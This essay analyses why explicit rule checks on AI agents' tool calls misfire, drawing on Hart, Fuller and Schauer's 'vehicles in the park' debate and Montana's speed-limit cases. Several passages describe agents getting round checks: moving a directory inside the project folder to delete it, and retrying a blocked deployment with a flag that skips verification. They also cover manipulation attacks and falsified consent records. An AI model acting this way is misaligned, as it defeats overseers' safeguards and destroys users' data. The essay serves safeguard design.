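# Why explicit rule checks on agent actions fail at the edges of their terms

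## What a rule check on an agent's action does and how it can err

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, chooses actions and other software carries them out. It can edit files, send email, move money or change a database, often for many steps in a row without human supervision. People who run agents therefore add safeguards. A common one is a program that checks each action against written rules before it happens, such as no payment above 5,000 dollars or no deletion outside a certain folder. Such rules are easy to read and take little compute to check. But they can fail because their conditions are fixed in advance and do not always cover the harm they should prevent. Lawyers described this problem long before anyone built an AI agent.

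### From proposed call to execution

Definitions of "agent" vary. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools to reach their goals. A tool here is a named operation that a developer lists for the model, along with the inputs it takes. The model requests an operation by producing a tool call, a short structured text that gives the operation's name and arguments. According to *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". Ordinary code reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result, and the model then makes another request or stops.

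A rule check runs after the model requests an action and before the action is executed. The developer registers a function that the agent software calls before every tool, and the tool runs only after the function returns an answer. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026), a specification from a vendor of such checks, puts this function in the software around the model because an attacker who tricks the model into requesting a forbidden transfer has still only produced a request. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) also separates what the model proposes from what the host program authorises.

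Written down, a rule check is a plain function. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define theirs as

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

and Uchibeke specifies a further outcome, escalate, which hands the decision to a person. So a check can allow, block or ask. Asking has its own cost. Users of Anthropic's coding agent accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

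The simplest rules are lists. The *allowlist* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term as a documented list of the specific elements that a policy permits. A denylist, which NIST calls a blocklist, names the elements that the policy blocks. The treatment of cases the rule's author forgot matters most. A check that blocks everything missing from its allowlist will block acceptable actions the author forgot to list, while a check that allows everything missing from its denylist will let through actions the author forgot to prohibit.

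A coding agent might have the rule "never delete files outside the project folder". A program that enforces it would parse the proposed command, look for delete operations, work out which location each file path refers to, and block the command if any location is outside the folder. The rule is meant to stop the agent from destroying things its user wants to keep, but the program can check only a description of the action, not its effects. For example, the command `rm -r /home/ana/photos` doesn't show whether a backup exists, whether the photos are duplicates, or whether Ana asked for the deletion an hour ago.

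It often helps to give a check a fuller description of the action. Reddy and colleagues, for example, built checks that read an airline's booking records as well as the call itself. But a fuller description does not make every rule exactly decidable. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) contrasts a cap on the total an agent may send one recipient in a day, which a program with a trusted clock can decide exactly, with a ban on emailing personal information to strangers, which depends on a judgement about content that only a fallible judge can make. Even a formally proven check can err. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a check whose decision procedure has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The proof establishes that the program applies the rule, but not that the rule is a good one, and the guarantee still depends on the written specification and on a component that must report the state of the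 environment accurately.

### A rule as a stand-in for its purpose

The standard account of why this happens comes from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), he describes a rule as a generalisation that stands in for a purpose, its "background justification". The purpose of a minimum driving age is that only responsible people should drive. Officials can check age more easily than responsibility, so the law sets the minimum at sixteen. Some fifteen-year-olds would drive carefully, so the rule is overinclusive, meaning it blocks cases its purpose gives no reason to block. It is also underinclusive, meaning it allows cases its purpose gives reason to block, since many reckless adults hold licences. Similarly, a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule is overinclusive because it excludes a well-behaved guide dog, and underinclusive because it doesn't exclude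 a bear.

The deletion rule also errs in both directions. It blocks the agent from deleting a scratch file that the agent itself wrote to the system's temporary directory. If the user asks for more disk space, it blocks the agent from clearing a cache of downloaded packages in the home folder, which the next build would fetch again. Neither deletion would have caused any loss. But the rule allows the agent to delete the only copy of a survey dataset, which is in the project folder and too big for version control, because the agent takes it for clutter. It also allows the agent to overwrite a settings file in the home folder with zero bytes, which erases the contents but leaves the file in place under the same name.

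The rule's author can patch each of these errors, but every patch is another generalisation. An exception for the temporary directory would let the agent act on the scratch file, but it would also remove protection from the temporary files of other programs running on the machine.

In Schauer's sense, something is a rule only when the decision-maker follows it even where it doesn't serve its purpose. He calls this entrenchment and develops the idea at length in *Playing by the Rules*, a book published the same year. A waiter who turns the guide dog away has treated "no dogs" as a rule, whereas one who lets it in has treated it as a rule of thumb and decided by the purpose behind it. Human institutions mostly fall somewhere between the two. A program that tests conditions can't decide by the purpose, because the purpose is not among its inputs. Rule checks on agents are therefore about as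 pure a case of entrenchment as possible, and whoever writes them must build in any good sense beforehand.

Schauer adds in a footnote that the two kinds of misfit may deserve different treatment. Letting in the guide dog seems a smaller assertion of authority than extending the rule to bears and pigs, though he warns that this depends on which official mistakes one fears more. With agents, loosening a rule probably calls for more care than tightening it, because a wrongly blocked action can usually be retried, while a wrongly permitted one can destroy the dataset.

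### Counting the errors

Measuring how often a check errs takes more than one number. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable actions that the check blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful actions that it allows. Precision is the share of its blocks that were correct. Because these measures have different denominators, a check can do well on one and very badly on another.

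An invented example makes the point. An agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 200 | 9,780 | 9,980 |
| Total | 216 | 9,784 | 10,000 |

The rule catches 16 of the 20 harmful actions, or 80%, so its false negative rate is 20%. It also blocks 200 of the 9,980 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 2.0%. Even with these rates, only 16 of its 216 blocks are correct, a precision of 7.4%, so a reviewer would find about twelve needless blocks for each correct one.

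Most of the rule's blocks are wrong because the base rate, the share of actions that are harmful, is low. Catching all 20 harmful actions would raise precision, the share of blocks that are correct, only to 9.1%, and halving the false positives would raise it to 13.8%. If 1,000 of the 10,000 actions were harmful and the rule kept the same two error rates, about 82% of its blocks would be correct.

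*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes the same problem in computer security. Its example is a small network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusive record would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a hundred false alarms a day, only about 2% would be genuine, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to learn to ignore them all. This is the main danger of low precision in a check that refers actions to a person for approval. If the check blocks actions itself and the agent can find another route, 200 needless blocks in 10,000 actions may be bearable.

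Rules vary widely in how often their blocks are correct. Reddy and colleagues tested theirs on a simulated airline help desk and compared every block with the benchmark's reference solution. Their rule on which reservations a customer may cancel blocked 161 calls, all correctly. Their rule on baggage allowances blocked 42 calls, only two of them correctly, although the same people wrote both rules from the same policy and both are deterministic. A third rule, which made the agent read a record before changing it, was correct on 70 of 90 blocks, or 78%. That share would likely be lower in everyday use, because the researchers had looked for a benchmark whose tasks provoke violations, and calls that broke the policy were probably much more common there than in ordinary work.

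### Where the errors come from

Error rates do not reveal why a check failed, and the why decides what could fix it.

Sometimes a term in the rule does not settle the case. It may be unclear whether moving a file to the trash counts as deleting it, or whether files are inside the project folder if they are reached through a link to a directory elsewhere on the disk. Legal philosophers use the term open texture for the possibility that a familiar word has no settled application to a case nobody foresaw. A court can hear argument about such a case, but a program returns an answer regardless, and it may be an answer nobody chose. For example, a check that compares paths as text and never follows links treats the linked files as inside the folder. The option to ask helps only where whoever wrote the check anticipated the doubt.

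The scratch file is a different kind of failure. It was outside the folder and the agent tried to delete it, so the rule clearly applied, but applying it worked against the rule's purpose. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, takes his clearest example of this from the legal theorist Lon Fuller. A station bans sleeping to stop people from living there, and a passenger nods off late at night while waiting for a delayed train. Sleep is a physiological state, so the passenger has clearly broken the rule. Sharper definitions fix unsettled terms, but the passenger's case needs an exception or a different rule.

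Some agents change what they do because a rule exists. An agent that is not allowed to delete a directory outside the project folder can move it inside and delete it there, and each step passes the check. An agent can do this without malice. In one incident that Anthropic describes, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent, still working on its assigned task, tried again with a flag that skips verification.

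Ray shows that a check's error rates on recorded, unblocked runs may not predict how it performs live, because blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next. In the airline tests, many blocked agents recovered and completed the task properly, which raised the overall success rate of GPT-4o mini, a small model, from 29.6% to 42.0%. On one task, though, the agent kept running into the same block and failed all five attempts.

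### Why people write rules anyway

Explicit rules remain popular despite these problems, and for good reasons. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), who present *AGENTSPEC*, a language for writing such rules, call rule-based safeguards auditable and predictable. In their example, a user tells an agent to send 100 dollars to Bob, the user's son. Because there may later be another Bob, a rule makes the agent ask for confirmation unless the recipient is a verified family member. Anyone can read that rule and predict what will happen. Afterwards, a reviewer can find in the log the exact condition that stopped a call; Uchibeke's specification requires a signed record of every decision. Rules are also fast. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds per decision over 1,000 trials, and Wang and colleagues report an overhead in milliseconds.

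The main advantage of a rule check is probably that users cannot persuade it to make an exception. In one of the airline tasks in the study by Reddy and colleagues, a customer tells a false story to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The check uses the booking record rather than the customer's story, so its result does not depend on the model's judgement. Agents handled the task correctly 16 times out of 16 with the checks, compared with at most once in 16 without them. The models were GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, both old by now, and a current model might catch the lie more often.

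Uchibeke reports a larger test, with a 5,000-dollar bounty for attackers. Attackers manipulated the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy and failed in all 879 attempts under a restrictive one. This result doesn't show how often the restrictive policy blocks legitimate actions, since a policy that blocked everything would also stop every attack.

The protection also holds only as long as an attacker can't falsify the facts the rule depends on. Some rules depend on whether the customer agreed to something, so some component has to convert a conversation into a record of consent. *LEANGUARD* explicitly excludes that conversion from its guarantee. If an attacker can get a false "yes" into the record, the check will treat the customer as having agreed.

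## The rule against vehicles in the park and what its words leave open

If a rule forbids an agent to delete files, it is unclear whether moving a file to the trash breaks the rule. Deleting the agent's own scratch file clearly breaks it but does no harm. Legal philosophers have argued about both problems since the 1950s, mostly through one example, a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park.

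### Hart's core and penumbra

The rule comes from a lecture that the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave at Harvard in 1957. In the published text, *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), Hart says that the rule plainly forbids a car, then asks about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Schauer thinks Hart almost certainly took the question from *McBoyle v. United States*, a 1931 Supreme Court case about whether an aeroplane was a "vehicle" under a statute against taking stolen vehicles across state lines.

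Hart argues that rules for behaviour must use general words, and that people can follow a general word only if it has a standard instance, a case where everyone agrees that it applies. An ordinary car is a standard instance of "vehicle". Hart calls such cases the core of settled meaning, and the debatable cases around them the penumbra. Debatable cases share some features with the standard instance and lack others, and new inventions keep adding to them. A bicycle, for example, carries a person but has no engine, while a toy car may have an engine but carry nobody.

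Neither the features of a bicycle nor logic can settle whether it counts as a vehicle under the park rule. Deduction can show that a particular bicycle must stay out only after somebody has decided that bicycles are vehicles. Hart writes that "someone must take the responsibility of deciding", and a sensible decision will depend on what the rule is for. He adds that this need not be a moral judgement, since the courts of a tyranny could decide doubtful cases intelligently by asking which punishment would frighten people most.

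Hart also describes a judge who decides badly. The judge pictures a standard car, picks out three of its features (normally used on land, able to carry a person, able to propel itself) and treats them as necessary and sufficient for being a vehicle in every context. This judge has to keep out an electric toy car and let in bicycles and aeroplanes, whatever the consequences. Hart says we might as well toss a penny, and doubts that any real judge has decided quite so automatically.

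A rule check is quite so automatic, and it gives no signal that its answer about the toy car was a guess.

Hart defended rules against the American legal realists, who had studied how courts decide cases and, in their more extreme moods, denied that rules control the outcome. He thought they were preoccupied with the penumbra of borderline cases, and he argued that there must be lines before there can be borderlines. Karl Llewellyn, himself a realist, had made the related point that lawsuits are a skewed sample. Schauer quotes him comparing litigated cases to homicidal mania, which is similarly unrepresentative of normal life. Collections of embarrassing mistakes by rule checks are skewed in the same way, because nobody writes up the thousands of calls on which the rule was obviously right.

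### Waismann's open texture and three things it is not

Hart later described this uncertainty as "open texture", a term he took from Friedrich Waismann. Waismann had belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who held that a statement is meaningful only if there is some way to verify it. He argued against that view in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, explains Waismann's reasoning that we cannot verify an empirical statement conclusively because we cannot define its terms exhaustively, and we cannot define them exhaustively because we cannot foresee every situation in which we might use them. For example, we define gold well enough to tell it from other metals, but the definition doesn't cover cases that nobody has thought of.

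J. L. Austin, another Oxford philosopher, imagined a bird that passes every test for being a goldfinch and then explodes or quotes Virginia Woolf. He thought we wouldn't know what to say about it, and that we wouldn't say we had been wrong to call it a goldfinch.

Waismann described open texture as something like the possibility of vagueness. He thought more accurate rules could cure vagueness but not open texture, because an unforeseen case can also raise doubts about the words in those rules. He made an exception for mathematics, where a term such as "natural number" has a complete definition. A cap of 5,000 dollars on payments contains terms of both sorts. 5,001 will always be more than 5,000, but somebody may well invent a way of moving value that is not clearly a payment.

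Hart's version appears in *The Concept of Law* (1961). The chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* explains that law must refer to general classes of persons, acts and things because it has to guide multitudes of people without further direction. Hart credits Waismann in an endnote, but his examples are bicycles and roller skates, which any drafter could have foreseen. *Closing In on Open Texture* (Thornton, 2023) argues that the two men were writing about different phenomena and that Hart's is closer to ordinary vagueness. Thornton attributes the confusion to translation. Waismann's German phrase, *Porosität der Begriffe*, means "porosity of concepts", but the English term "open texture" leaves out the word "concepts", which made it easy for lawyers to apply the term to rules or to law as a whole.

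Whatever the cause, the distinction matters to anyone writing a rule because the remedies differ. Rule writers can put bicycles on a list when they write the rule.

Take vagueness first. Children's ride-on cars come in every size from a plastic pedal car up to something like a golf cart, and no obvious point in the series separates toys from vehicles. The drafter can see the problem coming and end it with a weight limit. The limit will be somewhat arbitrary, but it will work. (Some rules are vague all the way through. A ban on "unreasonable" behaviour in the park would have hardly any core, and Schauer doubts that Hart and Fuller, his main critic, would have disagreed much about rules of that kind.)

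An ambiguous rule has two distinct readings. Suppose the sign at the gate bans "bicycles and scooters with motors". A woman on a pedal bicycle can't tell whether "with motors" applies to bicycles too. Her bicycle isn't a borderline case, and rewording the sign would remove one of the two readings.

A case shows open texture only if nobody had it in mind when the rule was written. One example is a man who cannot walk unaided and enters the park in a powered frame strapped to his legs, which carries his weight and moves him. He might be riding a machine or wearing one, and a drafter in 1958 would have had no view on which. The weight limit for toy cars doesn't settle the question. The example is a little unfair, because once somebody has thought of the powered frame, it is foreseeable, like the bicycle, and a drafter can deal with it, but there will be other cases that nobody has foreseen.

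A rule is defeasible if it can give way to an unwritten exception. For example, an ambulance might drive into the park to reach someone having a heart attack. The ambulance is clearly a vehicle, so defining "vehicle" more precisely doesn't settle whether the rule should apply to it.

### The truck on the pedestal

Lon Fuller's reply to Hart, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), appeared alongside Hart's lecture. Fuller imagines that some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. Other citizens think it an eyesore and object that the rule forbids vehicles. Fuller's example raises the question of whether the truck is in the core or the penumbra.

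Fuller took Hart to mean that a word has the same standard instances in every rule, whatever the rule is for, and he thought this untenable. He says a car seems an easy case only because we already see roughly what the rule is for. The rule might be meant to keep the park quiet or to protect people walking there, but either purpose would exclude a noisy car, so we don't notice that we considered a purpose at all. For the same reason, nobody asks whether the car is a Ford or a Cadillac.

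The sleeping passenger in the railway station comes from the same reply. Fuller compares him with a man who settles down in the station for the night with a blanket and pillow but is arrested before he falls asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge would fail in fidelity to law by fining the second man and releasing the passenger, even though only the passenger had slept. He plainly expects the answer no.

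The truck supports the conclusion that a clear application of a rule can be a bad one. If anything, it counts against the stronger conclusion that no application is clear until somebody consults the rule's purpose, which would mean that Hart's core does not exist. Schauer contrasts the truck with a bed of poppies. If the veterans had wanted to plant one as their memorial, nobody would have thought of citing the rule against vehicles. The truck is a good counterexample only because, unlike the poppies, it is a vehicle, and we know that before we ask what the rule is for.

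A defender of Fuller could reply that we sort trucks from poppies so easily because every plausible purpose of the rule gives the same result. This explains fairly well why the result seems right, but less well how we understand the sentence. Schauer observes that he can follow a New Zealand statute on corporate insolvency, a subject he knows nothing about, better than a French provision on free speech, a subject he knows well. Knowing the language helps him more than knowing the point of the law. Programs that test conditions are further evidence, since the deletion check sorts most commands as its author would without having the purpose as an input. Fuller could fairly respond that the author chose the conditions with a purpose in mind.

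Schauer also points out a flaw in the truck example. One might say that a truck bolted to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, and might say the same of a bronzed cannon or a tank with its moving parts welded. If so, the rule doesn't apply and its words don't conflict with good sense. He thinks Fuller would narrowly win that exchange, since people do speak of "disabled vehicles". Real cases show the conflict more clearly. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), a statute made it a crime to obstruct a mail carrier, and an officer had arrested one. The officer had obstructed a mail carrier in any ordinary sense, but the Supreme Court held that the statute did not extend to him. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a man stood to inherit under the will of the grandfather he had killed. The majority and the dissent agreed that the statute, read literally, gave him the property, but disagreed about whether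 to follow it.

### Whether every rule has unwritten exceptions

In *The Concept of Law*, Hart came close to saying that all rules contain unwritten exceptions. He treats legal rules as always open to exceptions that no one can list in advance, as though each rule ended with "unless" and a blank. On this view, even the plainest ban on vehicles already has room for the ambulance and the truck.

Schauer thinks Hart was generalising from English habits. Under the common law, which judges build up case by case, a judge may change a rule on the spot when it produces a ridiculous result, so that "no vehicles" becomes "no vehicles except war memorials". Other legal systems need not allow this. A legislature may prefer to accept occasional bad results rather than trust judges, officials or police officers to rewrite its rules whenever they believe they know better, because they may be wrong.

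Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, turns this into a general thesis. Legal rules have whatever open texture their language has, and no drafter can get rid of it. But any further openness, including openness to unwritten exceptions, is a feature of some rules in some legal systems, not a necessary feature of law or of rules. The legal philosopher Bayon notes that saying legal norms *can* be defeasible is very different from saying that they must be.

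Schauer's view seems stronger. A rule is defeasible only if somebody has the authority to make exceptions to it, and whether anybody does depends on the institution. A rule check with no route to a human reviewer is a clear example. Its terms can be as vague or open as those of the park rule, but it allows only the exceptions its author wrote into it.

According to Schauer, Hart conceded in 1983 that a legal system might fix the core of a rule by its purpose or its makers' intentions instead of its language, and might let the truck in on that basis. He and Fuller still differ on whether a legal system *must* work this way, and on the empirical question of how judges and lawyers usually decide.

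### Asking people whether someone broke the rule

Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) tried to settle some of the empirical questions by experiment. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* reports four studies with volunteers recruited through social media, some of them law students or law graduates.

The first study had 272 participants and used a restaurant instead of a park. The owner bans dogs after one of them runs about and barks, and does so to spare customers the nuisance. Each participant judged four of eight visitors, said whether the customer had broken the rule, and rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the visitor was a dog and whether it bothered other people. Some of the results were:

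| Visitor | Share who saw a violation | "Was a dog" (mean) | "Bothered customers" (mean) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misbehaved dog | 96% | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Quiet dog, easily taken for a toy | 90% | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| Guide dog | 48% | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Stuffed dog | 44% | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Robot dog | 27% | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Goldfish | 7% | 1.4 | 2.2 |

The text of the rule evidently had a strong influence on participants' judgments. Nine in ten thought the quiet dog broke the rule, though it hardly bothered anyone, while only about a quarter thought the robot dog did, though it bothered people. Participants rated the guide dog as slightly more of a dog than the quiet one and about equally harmless, yet barely half saw a violation. Neither the text nor the stated purpose explains this gap of 42 percentage points between the quiet dog and the guide dog. Most likely, participants assumed an exception for guide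 dogs that they knew from elsewhere, which would mean they saw the rule as defeasible for guide dogs but not for lapdogs.

The second study had 200 participants and used four rules, including bans on shoes in a house, sleeping in a station and vehicles in a park. The researchers varied whether the act went against the rule's text, its purpose, both or neither. Participants saw a violation 93% of the time when the act went against both and 4% of the time when it went against neither. They saw one 62% of the time when it went against only the text (the overinclusive cases) and 22% of the time when it went against only the purpose. The 98 participants with some legal training answered similarly (58% and 25%).

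The park rule was the only one that did not fit the pattern. Its overinclusive case was a toy car, which the researchers had assumed participants would see as breaking the text. Participants mostly denied that it did, rating it 2.5 out of 7. Hart had listed toy cars among his debatable cases.

The results so far favour Hart. The third study used 24 borderline cases, such as a driver who dictates text messages to his phone under a law against texting at the wheel. Each of the 175 participants answered only one kind of question, either whether the person broke the rule, whether he did what its text describes, or whether he deserved blame. Across the cases, verdicts about the rule correlated about as strongly with judgements of text (0.55) as with judgements of blame (0.61). Each average rests on only about ten answers, so the difference between the two correlations is not strong evidence that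 one relationship is closer than the other.

The researchers suspected that their way of asking had affected the results, so they tested this in the fourth study, using clear-cut cases and 364 participants. When participants judged violations without being asked about blame, acts that broke only the rule's text and acts that broke only its purpose both scored 3.5 on the seven-point scale. When the researchers also asked whether the person was morally blameworthy, the score for acts against the text rose to 4.6, while the score for acts against the purpose stayed at 3.5. Apparently people are more willing to judge violations by the rule's text when they can record their moral opinion separately. The effect of the added question was not statistically significant among participants with legal training.

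Struchiner and colleagues leave two explanations open. The ordinary idea of a rule may include both text and purpose, or it may be purely textual, with moral feelings interfering when people apply it. Either way, people often find a violation when the rule's purpose is unharmed, so Fuller was wrong if he meant that they never do. The results only partly support Hart, since the preference for text appeared with some wordings of the questionnaire and not others. That should worry anyone who wants a person or a language model to judge whether an action broke a rule.

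None of the studies included a question about what should happen next. A participant could think that the guide dog broke the rule and still think the owner should let it in.

### Silverman's program

The park rule is short enough to write as a program. Alexander Silverman's *Mind, Machine, And Metaphor* (2019, first published in 1993) does so to illustrate the limits of what was then called classical AI, in which systems reason by applying explicit rules to word-like symbols. Silverman explains that the computer understands a symbol such as VEHICLE only through its relations to other such symbols.

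Osterman (1994), in a review also titled *Mind, Machine, & Metaphor*, describes the program, which is meant to determine whether any vehicle is violating the ordinance. An appendix gives a version in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives what follows. Even simple results required extensive definitions. Silverman found no way to state in advance the essence of a vehicle that the park should exclude, so special cases such as emergency vehicles needed their own rules, added by hand.

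A much simplified rule in the same spirit, not Silverman's code, would be

violation(x) ← vehicle(x) and in_park(x) and not emergency(x)

The program correctly derives a violation for a delivery van on the grass. It also derives one, by the same steps, for Fuller's memorial (a tank, in Silverman's telling), because the memorial is a vehicle, is in the park and is not answering an emergency. These three conditions don't distinguish a monument from an ordinary vehicle.

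A condition about movement can't separate Fuller's truck from the vehicles the rule is meant to keep out. The truck is in perfect working order, so a rule against vehicles that are able to move still bans it. A rule against vehicles that are currently moving would allow it, but would also allow every parked van and abandoned car. Osterman reports that Silverman raised the comparison between the monument and an abandoned car. Both are motionless and may stay for years. They differ in why people put them there and how the town regards them, and a description of wheels, engines and locations leaves that out. If a programmer adds the fact memorial(x), the program will give the right answer, but only because a person has already judged the matter.

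Silverman also imagined a robot that would avoid definitions by putting barricades at the park entrance. Anything that got past would not count as a vehicle, and the police could catch the rest. Osterman calls this cheating, since the rule-based program was not allowed to miss cases. The comparison between the two kinds of AI is indeed unfair, but barricades have some merit as a way to run a park, and many parks do use posts set too close together for a car. The posts still impose a rule about width, though, which lets motorcycles in and keeps ambulances out.

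According to Osterman, Silverman thought the open texture of law rules out a complete solution, and he inferred that any mechanical application of law must fail. The first claim seems right, but the second depends on what counts as failure. A program that handles every car and van correctly and makes one mistake in twenty years, over a monument, would suit most towns well, provided that someone at the town hall can overrule it. Silverman himself looked to networks that learn from examples, so that no one has to spell out the rule, but he conceded that these also depend on ad hoc choices.

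### Adding "except memorials"

Suppose the town amends its rule to read "no vehicles in the park except memorials". This settles the legal dispute about the truck publicly and in advance. The patriots can put the truck on a pedestal, and officials who support them no longer have to pretend that it isn't a vehicle. A later official who dislikes the truck can't use the rule against it.

The exception for memorials fixes only one known case, so the rule still bans ambulances. It also bans the crane that has to drive in and lift the truck onto its pedestal, because a crane is a vehicle and not a memorial. The town could write "except memorials, emergency vehicles and vehicles engaged in the installation of memorials", but a gardener with a mower would then need another exception.

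The word "memorial" has its own penumbra of unclear cases. A bronze tank with a plaque clearly qualifies. It is harder to say whether a veteran's jeep does if it stands on the lawn for one weekend in November, or an estate car that a family wants to leave beside their late father's favourite bench. Even the truck could become a problem again if its admirers start the engine every year on the anniversary. The exception would still protect it as a memorial, even though a rule meant for quiet should prevent that noise. The exception to the old, overinclusive rule has therefore made the new one slightly underinclusive.

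The owner of an ice-cream van might screw a brass plate dedicated to the war dead to its side. Before the amendment, the plate would not have helped him bring the van into the park.

Under the amendment, a program must also determine whether something is a memorial. The author could define the word by features, such as a plaque and a pedestal, but that would repeat the mistake of Hart's mechanical judge. It would be more sensible for the program to consult a register of memorials approved by the town council. The program could then always classify the truck. The council would decide about the jeep, the estate car and the ice-cream van, and the program would look up those decisions.

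## Speed limits as fixed numbers and as a duty to drive reasonably

A town council can use a register to decide in advance which trucks and jeeps count as memorials and may enter the park, or it can ban "unsuitable vehicles" and have a warden judge each one at the gate. Legal writers call a directive a rule if its author fixes the conditions in advance, and a standard if someone must judge them case by case. "No faster than 75 miles per hour" is a rule and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, and Montana has tried both on the same roads.

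### Montana's "basic rule"

Montana required a "reasonable and prudent" speed from 1955 until 1974, when a national limit of 55 miles per hour took effect. It went back to the old law in 1995, according to *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*, from the radio station 930 KMPT. Cars had numerical limits only at night. The statute, *61-8-303. Speed restrictions* in the Montana Code Annotated (1997), was headed "basic rule", although it was a standard. It required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" given the traffic, their brakes, the vehicle's weight, the road's slope, width and surface, and the view ahead.

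The Montana Supreme Court's opinion in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) describes how this worked on a Sunday morning in March 1996. A highway patrolman followed Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles along Highway 200, at a steady 85 miles per hour, then ticketed him. It was daylight, the road was dry, and there was almost no traffic. But the road was narrow, with no shoulders, some hills and curves, and occasional bumps where frost had lifted the surface. The patrolman thought 85 was too fast for that stretch. He did not say what speed would have been acceptable, and he found no fault with Stanko's driving apart from the speed. Two juries convicted Stanko.

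At the Supreme Court, the justices asked the state's Attorney General what speed would have been reasonable there, and he said he could not give a number. One justice asked about a new car with good brakes on a clear, dry interstate with little traffic. He said it would depend on where the car was and ultimately on an officer's discretion. Montana had about 190 officers on the road and had given them no specific guidelines on when a speed became a violation. When the justice concluded that a driver just doesn't know, the Attorney General replied, "You don't know, but you have a lot of good guidance".

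The court ruled for Stanko, four votes to three, holding that the speed provision was unconstitutionally vague. Drivers could not tell in advance what the law prohibited, and it left police officers, judges and juries to decide a basic policy question, how fast is too fast, case by case. The statute listed factors but did not say how to weigh them. On Highway 200, some factors favoured Stanko and others did not, and combining them properly would have meant calculating sight and stopping distances for his car. The court observed that highway engineers normally do that work and then post a speed limit.

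In *State v. Stanko*, the state had argued that driving 85 miles per hour on that road was clearly illegal, so Stanko could not complain that the law was unclear in other cases. Justice Regnier, dissenting, also wanted to ask how clearly the statute applied to Stanko's conduct. This argument has some merit, because even a vague standard has some clear cases. 930 KMPT mentions accounts that put Stanko at 117 and 121 miles per hour within a few months, and few people would need a numerical limit to call 121 unreasonable on a narrow road with frost damage. The majority nevertheless struck the provision down for every speed.

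The court also left Montana's laws against reckless and careless driving in place, though "careless" is hardly more precise than "reasonable". It explained that the state could still punish people who lose control or endanger others, but could not punish speed alone without telling drivers what speed is too fast. Presumably it matters that speed is measured in numbers. A legislature can easily set a numerical limit, but it could not list all the ways to drive carelessly.

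The Attorney General then asked the legislature for fixed limits. *Montana looks for a quick solution on speed limits*, a news report from the time, said Montana was the only state without a numeric daytime speed limit for cars. The legislature adopted numeric limits in 1999. In the 2023 Montana Code Annotated, *61-8-303. Speed restrictions* sets the limit at 80 miles per hour on interstates outside urban areas, and at 70 by day and 65 by night on most other highways. "Daytime" runs from half an hour before sunrise to half an hour after sunset. On a two-lane road, a driver may exceed the limit by 10 miles per hour to overtake in a marked passing zone.

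A driver who repeated Stanko's trip under that law would be breaking it, however empty the road or good the car, so the limit is overinclusive if its purpose is to prevent dangerous driving. Montana also kept the standard. Even below the limit, drivers must slow to a speed that is reasonable and prudent for the traffic, visibility, weather and road, so driving at 65 in thick fog can be an offence. The Attorney General could not name a highest lawful speed, but the posted limit now sets one for roads without special hazards. A driver on a clear road knows that 70 is legal and 85 is not.

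### When a rule pays for itself

The Montana court treated the choice as a matter of fairness to drivers, while the legal economist Louis Kaplow treated it as a matter of cost. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually cost more to create, while standards usually cost more to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them afterwards. To set a speed limit, somebody has to study roads and accidents and choose a number. After that, a driver only has to read the sign and an officer only has to read the radar gun. A legislature can write "reasonable and proper" quickly, but then drivers, officers and sometimes juries have to work out what it means on each bend.

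If W is the cost of writing a directive, a is the cost of applying it once, and n is the number of times people apply it, the total cost is W + na. A rule and a standard cost the same when

n = (W of the rule − W of the standard) / (a of the standard − a of the rule)

Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 per use, and a standard costs 10 to write and 4 per use. The rule costs 90 more to write but 3 less per use, so the two break even at 30 uses.

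| Uses | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 110 | 50 |
| 30 | 130 | 130 |
| 100 | 200 | 410 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 4,010 |

Rules therefore suit situations that come up often, and speeding comes up constantly.

The situations also have to be alike. A rule's author has to work out the right answer for each type of case, which is worthwhile only if that type recurs. Cars travel on dry, straight highways millions of times a day, but a town may have to deal with a truck on a pedestal only once. In a directive with many clauses, n is the number of times each clause is used, so it can make sense to fix the common cases in advance and leave the rare ones to judgement, roughly as Montana's present law does.

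Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can easily find out what it requires. A driver who cannot work out the reasonable speed may guess too high or drive needlessly slowly at 45 to be safe.

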